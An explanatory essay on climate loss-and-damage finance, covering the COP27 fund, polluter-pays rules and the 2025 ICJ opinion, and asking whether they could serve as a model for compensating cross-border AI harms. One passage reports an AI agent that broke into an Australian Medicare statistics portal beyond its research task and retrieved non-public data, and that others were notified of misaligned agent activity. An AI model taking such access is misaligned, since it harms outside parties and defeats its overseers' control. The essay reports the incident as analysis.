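# Climate loss-and-damage finance and the polluter-pays principle as a model for compensating AI risk

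## What is climate loss and damage, and how could the idea apply to AI?

Loss and damage is harm from climate change that cutting emissions and adapting have not prevented, including harm that money cannot measure. Much of it falls on poor countries that have emitted little greenhouse gas, and many people argue that high emitters owe those countries compensation. In 2022, at the UN climate conference COP27, governments agreed to set up a fund for such damage. The demand for compensation draws on the older polluter-pays principle, under which whoever causes pollution should bear its costs.

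A few companies in a few countries train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but the failure or misuse of those systems could hurt people anywhere. If high emitters owe something to the countries that suffer from a warmer climate, AI companies and the countries that host them may owe something to the people their work endangers.

### Cutting emissions, adapting, and what remains

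Governments can respond to climate change by reducing its cause, which climate negotiators call mitigation. Mintz-Woo's *Compensation Duties* describes a successful court case that obliged the Dutch government to act in accordance with climate targets. Governments can also adapt, which means accepting that the climate will change and limiting the harm to people. *About Loss and damage*, an explainer from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), gives the standard example of a sea wall that keeps a rising sea out of a town. It also mentions low-lying islands that may become uninhabitable as the sea rises. Sea walls will not save some of these islands, and their disappearance would be loss and damage.

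Pakistan's 2022 floods show how large such harm can be. According to LSE's *The distinction between loss and damage from climate change*, they affected 33 million people, killed 1,600 and destroyed over 2 million houses, with losses of up to $40 billion. Climate change made the monsoon rain more intense, by an estimated 50 to 75%, so only part of those losses is due to climate change. Anyone seeking compensation for the flood has to separate that part from the rest.

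The line between adaptation and loss and damage depends partly on money. The World Resources Institute (WRI) notes that the UN has no official definition of loss and damage, and that the term also covers cases where a way to adapt exists but a community cannot afford it. If two towns face the same rising sea, one may suffer loss and damage because it cannot afford a sea wall. Damage to crops, homes and roads can be priced, at least roughly, but some other harms cannot. According to LSE, non-economic losses include damage to health, the loss of territory and cultural heritage, and the disappearance of indigenous knowledge.

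This harm becomes a claim against someone because of the mismatch between those who emitted and those who suffer. Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, reports that the United States produced around 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions from 1751 to 2017, and the European Union and the United Kingdom another 22%. India, Africa and South America produced around 3% each. The countries most exposed to climate damage are mostly lower-income ones that contributed least to it.

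### Who should pay for a cost that falls on others

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. When a power company sells electricity from coal to a factory, both sides gain, but the carbon dioxide adds to the warming that a farmer in another country, who had no part in the sale, has to live with. Because the price of the electricity leaves out this cost, the company and the factory burn more coal than they would if they had to pay for the damage. Making them pay "internalizes" the cost. Mintz-Woo defends a version of climate compensation on this basis, in which emitting is wrong only if the emitter doesn't make up for the harm. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in the magazine Noema, applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that companies feel freer to take risks when they do not bear the costs of the harms and risks they create.

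Besides this argument about incentives, there are two kinds of argument about justice, and much of the dispute over climate money comes from confusing them. Corrective justice is about repairing the wrongs one has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* gives the example of Bill, who steals Alice's computer. Bill must return or replace it, even if Alice is richer than she deserves to be, and even if a still richer third person, Charles, could more easily spare one. Only the wrongdoer has this duty, and he owes it only to the victim. Distributive justice is about fair shares, regardless of fault. If Alice loses her computer in a boating accident, she has no claim on Bill, though she might have one on a common insurance scheme to which everybody contributes.

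A flooded country can seek money from high emitters because they caused the damage, or from rich countries because it needs help and they can afford to give it. Blaming emitters requires proof of who caused what, while appealing to need avoids that requirement but gives the flooded country no better claim than a country struck by an earthquake.

Philosophers have mostly debated three rules for dividing the bill, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* sets out:

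- Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes pollution should bear its costs, in proportion to how much they have emitted.
- Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained from a harmful activity should bear its costs, even if they did not carry it out.
- Under the ability-to-pay principle, those with the most resources should bear the costs, whoever caused them.

Applied to past conduct, such as a country's emissions since industrialization, the polluter-pays principle goes by the name of historical responsibility.

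### AI developers, host states and everyone else

The counterpart of the high emitter is the AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies. Meta also trains large models in the United States, and Chinese companies publish models that trail the American leaders by some months. Australia has no such developer, and *Australia’s AI complacency*, a July 2026 commentary from Strategic Analysis Australia, also lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with "their Chinese rivals".

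A host state is a country with legal authority over an AI developer or its data centers. The United States and China matter most. Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London, and other countries also have data centers, but the group is still small. In the United Nations' *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, the president complained that only a few nations host the data centers that power AI, that its benefits are concentrated, and that most of the world, especially the Global South, is still left out.

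AI's harms can spread further than its benefits. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) defines cross-border AI harms as those whose effects, scale or causes extend beyond one state's territory, and focuses on third parties rather than the companies that build or use the systems. Some of Tran's cases are small, such as that of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. Others involve a chain of companies. For example, a firm in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American company's free model, and the chatbot might give patients bad advice. The law has not settled whether the American company would share the blame. Three kinds of harm are most relevant to the comparison with climate.

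**Cross-border security incidents** have already happened. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software, broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent got into another agency's portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12. The company emailed the Australian agency on September 10, at an address meant for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard about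 it nine days later.

Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the breach "relatively minor" and said that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was nonetheless "extremely concerned" and objected to how long OpenAI had taken to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that by September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity".

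The Medicare breach fits the definition of an externality unusually well. The agent was doing an internal job for a foreign company, and the Australian agency was not party to any transaction involving it, like a farmer downwind of someone else's coal plant. The case also differs from the usual climate case because Australia is rich. Most wealthy countries, like most poor ones, have no leading AI developer, so being an outsider to AI development does not imply poverty in the way that being a low emitter usually does.

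**Economic disruption.** The evidence for this kind of harm is thinner, and the mechanism is less like pollution. Suppose a country earns much of its foreign income from call centers, bookkeeping and routine programming for clients abroad. If AI systems start doing that work more cheaply, the clients save money and the developers earn fees, while the workers and their government lose income. Governments outside the AI-producing countries have begun to raise the general worry. In UN debates summarized by Digital Watch, Malawi warned that AI without clear governance risks deepening inequalities. But people often lose income to cheaper competitors, and few people think the competitor owes them compensation. A claim for compensation for AI's economic effects therefore needs a basis beyond the loss itself, such as the speed of the change or the absence of any share in the gains.

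This dependence also carries political risks. *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that developing countries can become locked in to models from the United States or China, and that a small group could use these models to seize power in a developing country before this happens anywhere else. This is a prediction, and much would depend on local politics as well as on the developer.

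Tran describes **global catastrophe** as harm that no single state can regulate or repair, such as AI-enabled military or nuclear systems starting or escalating a conflict. Jones mentions another possibility from the literature on global risks, that a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could have goals that lead it to wipe out humankind. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In September 2025, even senior employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined other experts in asking governments for a binding international agreement on "red lines" for AI, as PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) reported.

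A catastrophe of this kind would also harm the host states, whereas the largest emitters can mostly afford to hold back rising seas with walls. Any injustice lies more in who decided to take the risk and who stood to gain from it than in who would suffer.

Some of the harm AI does is also ordinary pollution. Data centers use electricity, and much of the world's electricity still comes from burning fossil fuels. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, also lists mining, water use, toxic substances and electronic waste, and finds that these burdens are concentrated in regions that extract resources and in low- and middle-income countries. The polluter-pays principle applies directly to all of these harms. A ton of carbon dioxide from a data center does the same damage as a ton from a steelworks, and existing climate rules can treat it the same way. It is harder to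 say whether the principle can extend from emissions to the danger of what AI systems do.

### The argument for transfer

Stated step by step, the case for carrying the climate argument over to AI looks like this:

1. **AI developers impose risk on people in countries that have no such developers.** The Medicare breach supports this for small incidents. For economic disruption and catastrophe the premise is more speculative, and even if it is true of the industry as a whole, a bill has to name a company and an amount. "Can a developer's share of AI harm be measured like a share of emissions?" tests whether anyone can do that.

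2. **These outsiders have not consented to the risk, and they gain less from AI than the developers and host states do.** Many people outside the host states use AI products by choice, which may amount to consent to some of the risks of using them. It is hardly consent to a break-in at a government agency, still less to a global catastrophe. "Should those who profited pay?" examines who gains, and "Can compensation be owed for a risk before harm occurs?" takes up consent.

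3. **Whoever imposes such risk on others owes them compensation.** Law already contains something close to this. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must generally pay for the damage even if it took every precaution, as Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous Let's Treat It That Way* explains in arguing for the same treatment of advanced AI. But the blasting company pays when debris hits a house; it owes the neighbors nothing for the days on which the debris missed. "Should those who caused the danger pay?" tests the duty to pay for harm one has caused. The more ambitious claim, that exposure to risk by itself earns people a share of AI's gains, belongs to "Can compensation be owed for a risk before harm occurs?".

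4. **Therefore AI developers, or their host states, owe these outsiders compensation.** The "or" hides a gap, since a company's debt is not automatically its government's. "Does international law make states pay for climate damage, or for AI damage?" tests whether the law closes that gap. "Should those most able to pay bear the cost?" considers a route to much the same payers that does not depend on their having imposed any risk at all.

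## What has the fund agreed at COP27 become?

Countries that suffer climate damage can now apply to a fund, but it is small, and no government has to pay into it. By October 2026 governments had pledged $822 million to the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, which had not yet paid anything to a country in need. Its Board is due to consider the first projects on December 15–18, 2026. The small island states that first proposed such a scheme, in 1991, wanted compulsory contributions set by a formula.

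### The 1991 insurance pool

In December 1991, during negotiations on the first climate treaty, Vanuatu proposed an International Insurance Pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States. Industrialized countries would pay into the pool, which would compensate small islands and low-lying coastal developing countries for loss and damage from sea-level rise. Toussaint (2023), in *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law*, reconstructs the proposal from archives and interviews with participants in the talks.

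Half of each country's contribution would have depended on its gross national product and half on its carbon dioxide emissions in the previous year. A country with 30% of the group's income and 40% of its emissions would have paid 35% of the bill. The formula came from a 1963 convention on nuclear accidents. It combined two principles from the last section, ability to pay and polluter pays, but the polluter-pays half ignored emissions from earlier years. A country that had burned coal for 150 years and then switched to nuclear power would have paid very little for its coal emissions. Toussaint thinks the drafters were probably copying the international oil-spill fund rather than making a tactical concession. That fund bases its charges on the oil received in the year before a spill.

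The pool would have paid nothing for the first ten years after the treaty. After that, it would have paid only once both sea level and its rate of rise had passed agreed thresholds. Valuers would have priced the property at risk in advance. The pool would have covered land that people had to abandon and the cost of living with higher water, such as raising buildings. A separate climate fund would have paid for sea walls, which counted as adaptation. Industrialized countries opposed the pool even though one estimate at the time was that no claim might arise for several decades.

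They did so even though the plan did not hold anyone liable. Under the nuclear and oil-spill conventions, the owner of the plant or ship pays up to a limit, whether or not the owner was at fault, and a common pool covers damage above that limit. The island states borrowed only the common pool. Michael Wilford, the maritime and insurance lawyer who did most of the drafting, thought ordinary liability would not work for climate damage because it was too hard to prove who had caused what. The islands also knew that the United States and others would reject anything that resembled liability.

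The 1992 treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), included neither the pool nor the polluter-pays principle. Early that year, at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, developing countries led by India, China and Brazil softened their position on guilt and historical responsibility to keep the United States, then the largest emitter, in the treaty. According to Toussaint, this led to the loss of a paragraph on the polluter-pays principle and the North's duty to compensate. The treaty acknowledges that developed countries had produced most emissions and calls on them to take the lead, but it does not give their emissions as the reason.

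### From Warsaw to COP27

For the next two decades the climate talks produced little on loss and damage. In 2013, at COP19, governments set up the Warsaw International Mechanism, which has a committee to gather knowledge, coordinate the organizations involved and encourage support, but no money to hand out. A later body, the Santiago Network, arranges technical advice and took on its first case, in Vanuatu, in 2025. At COP26 in 2021, 134 developing countries asked for a finance facility but did not get one.

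In *Reading Between the Red Lines*, Burkett (2016) describes two red lines at the 2015 Paris conference. The least developed countries and the small island states insisted on a separate article on loss and damage, while developed countries, above all the United States, refused any article that might open a path to liability and compensation. Both sides more or less got their way. Article 8 of the Paris Agreement is about loss and damage, and governments stated in the accompanying UNFCCC decision that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

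That sentence became known as paragraph 51. According to the legal commentary *Article 8 of the Paris Agreement*, most developed states had little interest in creating a basis for financial claims. Martínez Blanco (2021), in *Loss and Damage*, a report for a Costa Rican campaign group, counts the paragraph among the worst moments in climate diplomacy for the people most exposed to climate change. But the paragraph covers only Article 8 and leaves open whether a state could be liable under some other rule of law.

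The same exclusion applied at COP27 in Egypt. Developing countries had campaigned to put money for loss and damage on the formal agenda, and on the first day the conference agreed, subject to conditions that its president read aloud. One was that the item would not involve liability or compensation. Vulnerable countries therefore accepted the exclusion before they could start negotiating about the money. Two weeks later, governments decided to create the Fund.

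### The rules adopted at COP28

A committee of 10 members from developed countries and 14 from developing countries worked out the fund's details in 2023, and governments adopted its proposals on the first day of COP28 in Dubai. The full rules are in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-eighth session* (2024). Their preamble restates the shared understanding that the arrangements rest on "cooperation and facilitation" and involve no liability or compensation.

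Governments urged developed countries to continue their support and encouraged other countries to provide some "on a voluntary basis". They invited contributions for the start-up money, with developed countries continuing to take the lead. The grammar leaves it unclear whether "voluntary" applies to everyone or only to the other countries, and governments still argue about it. In practice all payment is voluntary, since the rules contain no formula, minimum or penalty. Developing countries had asked for a fund able to spend at least $100 billion a year, but developed countries kept any figure out. A March 2026 Climate Funds Update briefing by Liane Schalatek of the Heinrich Böll Foundation compares these rules with those of the Green Climate Fund, an older UN fund for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. That fund's 2011 founding document stated plainly that it would receive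 money from developed countries.

Developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change are eligible for money from the Fund. The rules do not list these countries, and eligibility does not depend on a country's own emissions, so a developing country with high emissions can qualify on the same terms as an island that emits almost nothing. When dividing the money, the Board must consider needs, the scale of a disaster relative to the country's capacity to respond, and estimates of recovery costs. It must also guarantee a minimum share to small island states and the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest. Applicants do not have to show whose emissions harmed them, so the Fund distributes money by need, as an aid agency would.

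The fund's Board has 26 members, 12 from developed countries and 14 from developing ones. Of the 14 developing-country seats, Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean have three each, small island states and the least developed countries have two each, and developing countries outside these groups share one. The Board tries to reach consensus and otherwise needs a four-fifths majority of those voting. If all 26 vote, a decision needs 21 votes, so the developing countries would need at least seven members from developed countries to join them, and any six members can block a decision.

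The World Bank houses the Fund's secretariat and, as trustee, holds and invests contributions and transfers them when the Board decides. The arrangement is initially for four years. Developing countries resisted it, fearing that a body outside the climate treaties would weaken the Fund's accountability to them. Developed countries replied that the Bank could get the Fund running faster and attract more money. During the 2023 talks the Bank also proposed a 17% hosting fee, which angered several delegates, according to Down To Earth's *Pay attention to what's happening with the Loss & Damage Fund*. Governments eventually attached 11 conditions to the arrangement, including that the Fund's own rules must override the Bank's where appropriate and that all developing countries must be able to get money directly, without going through a development bank or a UN agency.

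The Bank met its deadlines for setting up the trust fund, but direct access has been harder. Under its agreement with the Fund, money can go only to organizations whose safeguards match those of the development banks, and the Bank must be satisfied with how the Board checks this. Hong (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* that the Bank is not satisfied. In July 2026 the dispute held up a program to help countries prepare for funding. If the Bank signs the agreements, the Board must first approve every recipient's safeguards. Richard Sherman of South Africa proposed that the Board's co-chairs sign instead, but members from the European Union and France objected. So far the developing countries' worry about the Bank looks better founded than the promise of speed. The Board must start an independent assessment of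 the Bank's performance by its first meeting of 2027 and report the results by November 2028.

### Money pledged, signed over and paid

To contribute, a government announces a pledge, usually at a conference, then signs an agreement with the Fund's trustee, and finally pays. Press reports often give only the amount pledged, which is far larger than the amount covered by signed agreements or the amount paid.

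| Date | Pledged | Signed over | Paid in |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $661 million | no figure | no figure |
| November 2024 | $731 million | no figure | no figure |
| July 2025 | $789 million | no figure | $348 million |
| February 2026 | $817 million | $591 million | $445 million |
| October 2026 | $822 million | no figure | no figure |

The first two pledge totals come from UN decisions, and the second is in UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage and guidance to the Fund* (2026). The July 2025 figure of $348 million available comes from a joint statement by the Board's developing-country members, quoted in Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. Climate Funds Update took the signed and paid figures for 2026 from the Bank's accounts on February 7. The $822 million is from The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to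 provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). Most pledges are in currencies other than the dollar, so exchange rates explain some of the smaller changes.

By February 2026, Germany and the United Kingdom had paid their pledges more or less in full. France had paid about half of its €100 million pledge. Italy had also pledged €100 million but had not signed an agreement, while the United Arab Emirates had signed for $100 million and paid $15 million. The United States, which is responsible for about a quarter of all carbon dioxide emissions up to 2017, had paid its whole pledge of $17.5 million, about 2% of all pledges. The Emirates pledged almost six times as much as the United States, although it counts as a developing country under the treaties and was therefore only encouraged to pay.

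New pledges have also slowed, to about $112 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025. Estimates of what developing countries need vary widely, but campaigners and Climate Funds Update both cite around $400 billion a year. All government pledges since 2023 total about 0.2% of that annual amount. The Fund's first regular fundraising round will not start until 2027, and in Down To Earth's *Global loss and damage fund may dry up by 2027*, 200 organizations warn that the money could run out around then. They want governments to provide at least $50 billion a year from 2027 and $400 billion a year by 2035.

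### 176 requests and no approvals

At a meeting in Barbados in April 2025, the Board agreed on a start-up phase of $250 million, to be given in grants of $5 million to $20 million each. At least half of the money is for small island states and the least developed countries. Several other developing countries accepted this minimum only on the understanding that it would not bind the Fund later. The call for proposals opened in late 2025.

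By June 29, 2026, the Fund had received 176 requests totaling $2.8 billion, 11 times the $250 million on offer. The average request was for $15.9 million, so the money would pay for about 15 of them.

When the Board met in Manila on July 8–10, the secretariat had finished processing four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, with a combined budget of $77.4 million, but the Board did not consider them. It asked the secretariat for a "starter package" of projects that would test different approaches, and moved its next meeting from October to December 15–18 to allow time to prepare it. It also added $92 million to the start-up phase for this package, plus $8 million for fees. According to Hong, developed countries had wanted to wait until the meeting after that.

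The Board had a reason to wait, because approving requests in the order in which they are ready would send the money to governments with experienced proposal writers, which may not represent the people in greatest need. A member from the Cook Islands warned against a first-come, first-served system for this reason. In response to talk of oversubscription, Belize's member said that countries should not have to compete for a place in the queue and that the remedy was more money. Antigua and Barbuda's member, Ruleta Camacho-Thomas, said that the Board was "trading off on people's lives". A fairer procedure can improve the choice of 15 or 20 projects, but more than 150 applicants will still get nothing from this round.

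The Board also argued over whether its fundraising plan should speak of "encouraging" new contributions, as developed countries wanted, or "urging" them, as developing countries wanted and governments had done at COP28. The developing countries won, but developed countries blocked a proposal to hold a pledging conference in 2026.

### Nepal

On August 26, 2026, an avalanche of ice and rock sent floods down the Bhote Koshi river in Nepal. The New Indian Express reported more than 1,400 people dead and over 5,000 missing. Nepal asked the Fund for help. On October 22, the Board held its first extraordinary meeting and set aside $20 million, the most a country can request in one application. It was the first time the Fund had reserved money for any country.

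Nepal cannot spend the $20 million yet. It must first submit a proposal to the Board, which has no firm date for approving it. *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), by the campaign group Fill The Fund, cites government estimates of at least $2.69 billion in loss and damage and at least $4.71 billion for recovery and reconstruction. The $20 million is about 0.4% of the recovery figure. The Board also reserved $1.6 million for an oversight fee.

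The previous year, after a hurricane had destroyed part of Jamaica, the Fund's French co-chair had said that the Fund was meant for the stage after humanitarian relief. In Nepal's case, board members from the least developed countries, Africa and Asia-Pacific demanded the meeting, and campaigners pressed for it for seven weeks. Jan Dusík of the European Union said that the Board could learn from the decision but should not treat it as a precedent. Pakistan's member, Ali Tauqeer Sheikh, told him not to "define the boundaries for learning". Unless the decision becomes a precedent, the next flooded country will have to start its own campaign for the same treatment.

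All this strains the Fund's reserves. The start-up money, the July additions and the money for Nepal total about $372 million, if none of the sums overlap. According to the 200 organizations, $448 million has been paid into the Fund.

### COP31

At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, governments failed to agree on the main political text but adopted many separate decisions, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. One of these decisions gave guidance to the Fund. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) follows the drafts of this guidance and shows what governments removed.

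An early draft would have had the Board prioritize procedures for rapid payment and consider triggers that would release money after an extreme event. China wanted a deadline so the next disaster would not require another emergency meeting. The European Union called this micromanagement of the Board, and the passage was removed. The final text only encourages the Board to learn from the start-up phase and from its response to Nepal.

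The passage on money was weakened and then removed. The least developed countries favored a version that called on developed countries to provide "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". The weaker version recognized the importance of adequate and predictable resources but did not say who should provide them. The Arab Group tried to add a reference to the COP28 paragraph that urges developed countries to pay. The European Union and Canada opposed the reference, although they had agreed to that paragraph three years earlier.

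These deletions did not change the Fund's rules. Its founding document still refers to adequate and predictable resources and still lists rapid payment among the methods the Board may use. The 2025 COP30 decision had also named rapid payment as part of the Board's future work. But at COP31 developing countries lost a new instruction to the Board and a new request for money, shortly before the 2027 fundraising round. The Fund's director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, told Pacific leaders at the conference that the Fund had to move "from being ridiculous to being relevant", according to PINA's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026).

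### Solidarity or debt

Developed countries describe their payments as cooperation. When members of Congress asked John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, what the new Fund might oblige the United States to do, he said the country would not pay climate reparations. The European Union and others have accepted somewhat more sympathetic language, but no developed country has agreed that it owes the Fund a particular sum.

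In the negotiations before COP28, developing countries argued that developed countries were obliged to pay for the effects of their pollution. They cited the polluter-pays principle and common but differentiated responsibilities, the treaty principle that states' duties vary with their contribution to the problem and their capabilities. After the Nepal decision, Tasneem Essop of the campaign network CAN International likewise said that rich countries cannot treat their obligations as a matter of goodwill. Some campaigners ask for more than money. Toussaint cites an earlier proposal by Burkett under which reparations require an apology, a payment that gives the apology weight, and a guarantee that the wrong will not happen again. The Fund offers only a payment, which its rules do not present as making up for a wrong.

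The camps do not divide strictly into rich and poor countries. Avinash Persaud, who was climate finance envoy to the prime minister of Barbados, thought it unhelpful to confuse the Fund with reparations, because reparations pay for past deeds while the Fund pays for recovery. His position may be partly tactical, since the word "reparations" may drive donors away. But it is also coherent, because a country that has lost its roads and hospitals needs them rebuilt whatever the donor calls the money.

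The distinction between compensation and charity matters because it determines who sets the amount. If the payments were compensation, contributors would owe all or a share of the cost of the damage and would be in default if they paid less. Contributors to the Fund instead choose how much to give and can stop at any time, so by this test its income is charity. Its governance is less like ordinary aid, because recipients hold most of the seats on the Board and donors cannot direct the money without them. This gives recipients considerable control, though over a small amount of money.

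### Was dropping liability the price of having a fund?

Without the exclusion of liability, there would quite possibly be no fund. In Paris, developed countries accepted an article on loss and damage, Article 8, together with a sentence that ruled out liability under it. At COP27 they agreed to discuss a fund on the same condition. Burkett's account of the negotiating red lines suggests that there would have been no Article 8 without the exclusion. The United States had fought any hint of historical responsibility since 1991, and it is hard to see why it would have given way on the fund without the same protection.

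But the insurance pool did not involve liability either, and developed countries still rejected it, so giving up liability was not enough to get a fund in 1991. Much changed over the next 31 years, including the amount of visible damage, the unity of the developing countries, and the terms, which became easier for the payers. The pool would have charged each industrialized country according to a formula, while the Fund accepts whatever each country offers. Vulnerable states gave up compulsory contributions as well as liability, and losing the contributions is probably the bigger reason the Fund is so short of money.

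These two concessions can be separated. The oil-spill fund collects contributions according to how much oil its members receive, without having to find any of them at fault, and a climate fund could do the same with emissions. Toussaint argues that a fund without any admission of wrongdoing obscures why polluters in particular should pay, which may make this harder. Governments that accept no responsibility can more easily refuse a formula that charges them for emissions. Still, they accept compulsory dues in other organizations without admitting fault, so refusing to admit it here does not rule out a duty to pay.

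Nobody can know whether the island states would have done better by holding out. They might have had no fund at all, and so no $20 million for Nepal. They also gave up less than the word "exclusion" suggests. When they signed the 1992 treaty, several of them declared that they kept their rights under the general law on liability for damage. Paragraph 51 covers only one article of one agreement, and the COP28 paragraph on who should pay has a footnote that preserves every country's position in future negotiations. Vulnerable states could still pursue compensation outside the Fund, and they took their claim to the International Court of Justice, which gave its opinion in 2025.

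## Does international law make states pay for climate damage, or for AI damage?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, advised in July 2025 that a state that takes too little care over greenhouse gas emissions may have to compensate the countries it harms. The Court based this on a general duty to prevent serious harm abroad, and declined to apply the polluter-pays principle. No international court has ruled on a state's responsibility for harm done by AI. The general duty probably covers some dangerous AI, but a state that regulated its AI developers with reasonable care would owe nothing under it, however large the damage.

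### The polluter-pays principle from 1972 to 1992

The OECD (1972), an organization of mostly rich industrial countries, recommended that its members follow guiding principles on environmental policy and trade. In these principles, "polluter pays" had a narrower meaning than it has today. The polluter was to pay for the prevention and control measures that public authorities had decided on, and the price of the product was to reflect that cost.

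The OECD's original polluter-pays principle gave nobody a claim for climate loss and damage. If a government ordered a paper mill to filter its waste water, the mill had to pay for the filter, without a subsidy that would let it undercut foreign mills. But the principle gave no compensation to a fisherman downstream whose catch still suffered from the pollution that got through. The OECD accepted that reducing pollution beyond a certain point might cost too much to be worthwhile, and it expressly excluded pollution that crosses borders.

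Governments adopted a broader version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Principle 16 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* refers to the cost of pollution, which could include the fisherman's losses. But it is a recommendation to national authorities, who "should endeavour" to make polluters pay while considering the public interest and without distorting trade and investment. A government can follow Principle 16 by taxing its own coal plants, and the principle doesn't require it to pay a foreign government.

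### The duty to prevent harm abroad

A separate line of law concerns what states owe each other. It goes back to a dispute over a smelter in British Columbia whose sulfur dioxide damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to pay for the damage, control the smelter's emissions, and pay for any further harm they caused.

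In 1949 the ICJ applied a similar rule in the Corfu Channel case, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships and killed sailors. The Court held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government's knowledge, and a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines itself. The rule matters for AI because it is not specific to pollution.

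Lawyers then argued for half a century over whether a state should also pay when it was not at fault. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) follows this dispute through the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law. In the 1950s the Commission's members were thinking of American nuclear tests in the Pacific. Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico wanted a new standard of responsibility for an age in which people could release forces they could not control. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice of the United Kingdom replied that the Corfu Channel judgment required an element of fault.

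At the UN's 1972 environment conference in Stockholm, Brazil, China, Canada, Australia and several others proposed strict liability, which means paying for damage even if one was not careless, but the conference kept to negligence. The International Law Commission returned to the question in 1978 and gradually abandoned strict liability for states. Its 2001 draft articles cover the prevention of harm. Under its 2006 draft principles, states should ensure that victims can claim against the operators of hazardous activities in domestic law. Fault therefore remained the general rule when the question of climate damage reached the ICJ.

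### The Court's opinion of July 2025

In 2019, law students in the Pacific began campaigning for an advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice, and Vanuatu took up their idea. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court, by consensus, what international law requires of states on climate change and what the consequences are if they fall short. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026), 96 states took part in the hearings. The judges were unanimous, and their full reasoning is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry considerable weight as statements of existing law.

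Some states had argued that the polluter-pays principle was part of the law the Court should apply, but the Court disagreed. None of the climate treaties contains the principle. States have adopted it in domestic law and in some treaties on particular industries, mostly by making private operators strictly liable for hazardous activities. But they have not accepted that it applies directly between them unless they write it into a treaty. The Court cited a 2004 arbitration between the Netherlands and France over payments for reducing salt pollution in the Rhine.

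Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, notes that the polluter-pays principle was the only one of the general principles considered that the Court left out. The Court did accept the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which partly resembles polluter-pays because it takes account of a country's historical emissions. However, that principle creates no obligations of its own, so a court can use it to expect more of a rich, high-emitting state but not to order that state to pay.

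The Court relied instead on the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. This duty is part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. It binds even states that leave the climate treaties. The standard is due diligence, which means that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent the harm but does not have to succeed. It needs laws that cover public and private operators, along with monitoring and enforcement. It must also seek out scientific information, assess the risks of major projects, and sometimes notify and consult other states. The Court expects more from states with greater resources. For climate change it called the standard "stringent", because the risk is scientifically beyond dispute.

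The unlawful act is therefore a state's failure to take appropriate action on greenhouse gas emissions, not the emissions themselves. The Court said such a failure might involve, for example, fossil fuel production, subsidies or exploration licenses. Several states had objected that they could not be held responsible for the emissions of private companies. The Court replied that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies, not for their emissions.

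This could make the bill much smaller than under the polluter-pays principle. Suppose a country emits 100 million tons of carbon dioxide in a year, and a diligent government would have reduced that to 80 million. Under the polluter-pays principle, the country would be liable for all 100 million tons, but under the Court's reasoning it would arguably be liable only for the extra 20 million. The bill also depends on when the duty began, which the Court left open. About 58% of all emissions between the start of industrialization and 2019 came before 1990, the year the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report. If the duty did not apply to greenhouse gases before then, most of the emissions behind the moral argument for historical responsibility would create no legal liability.

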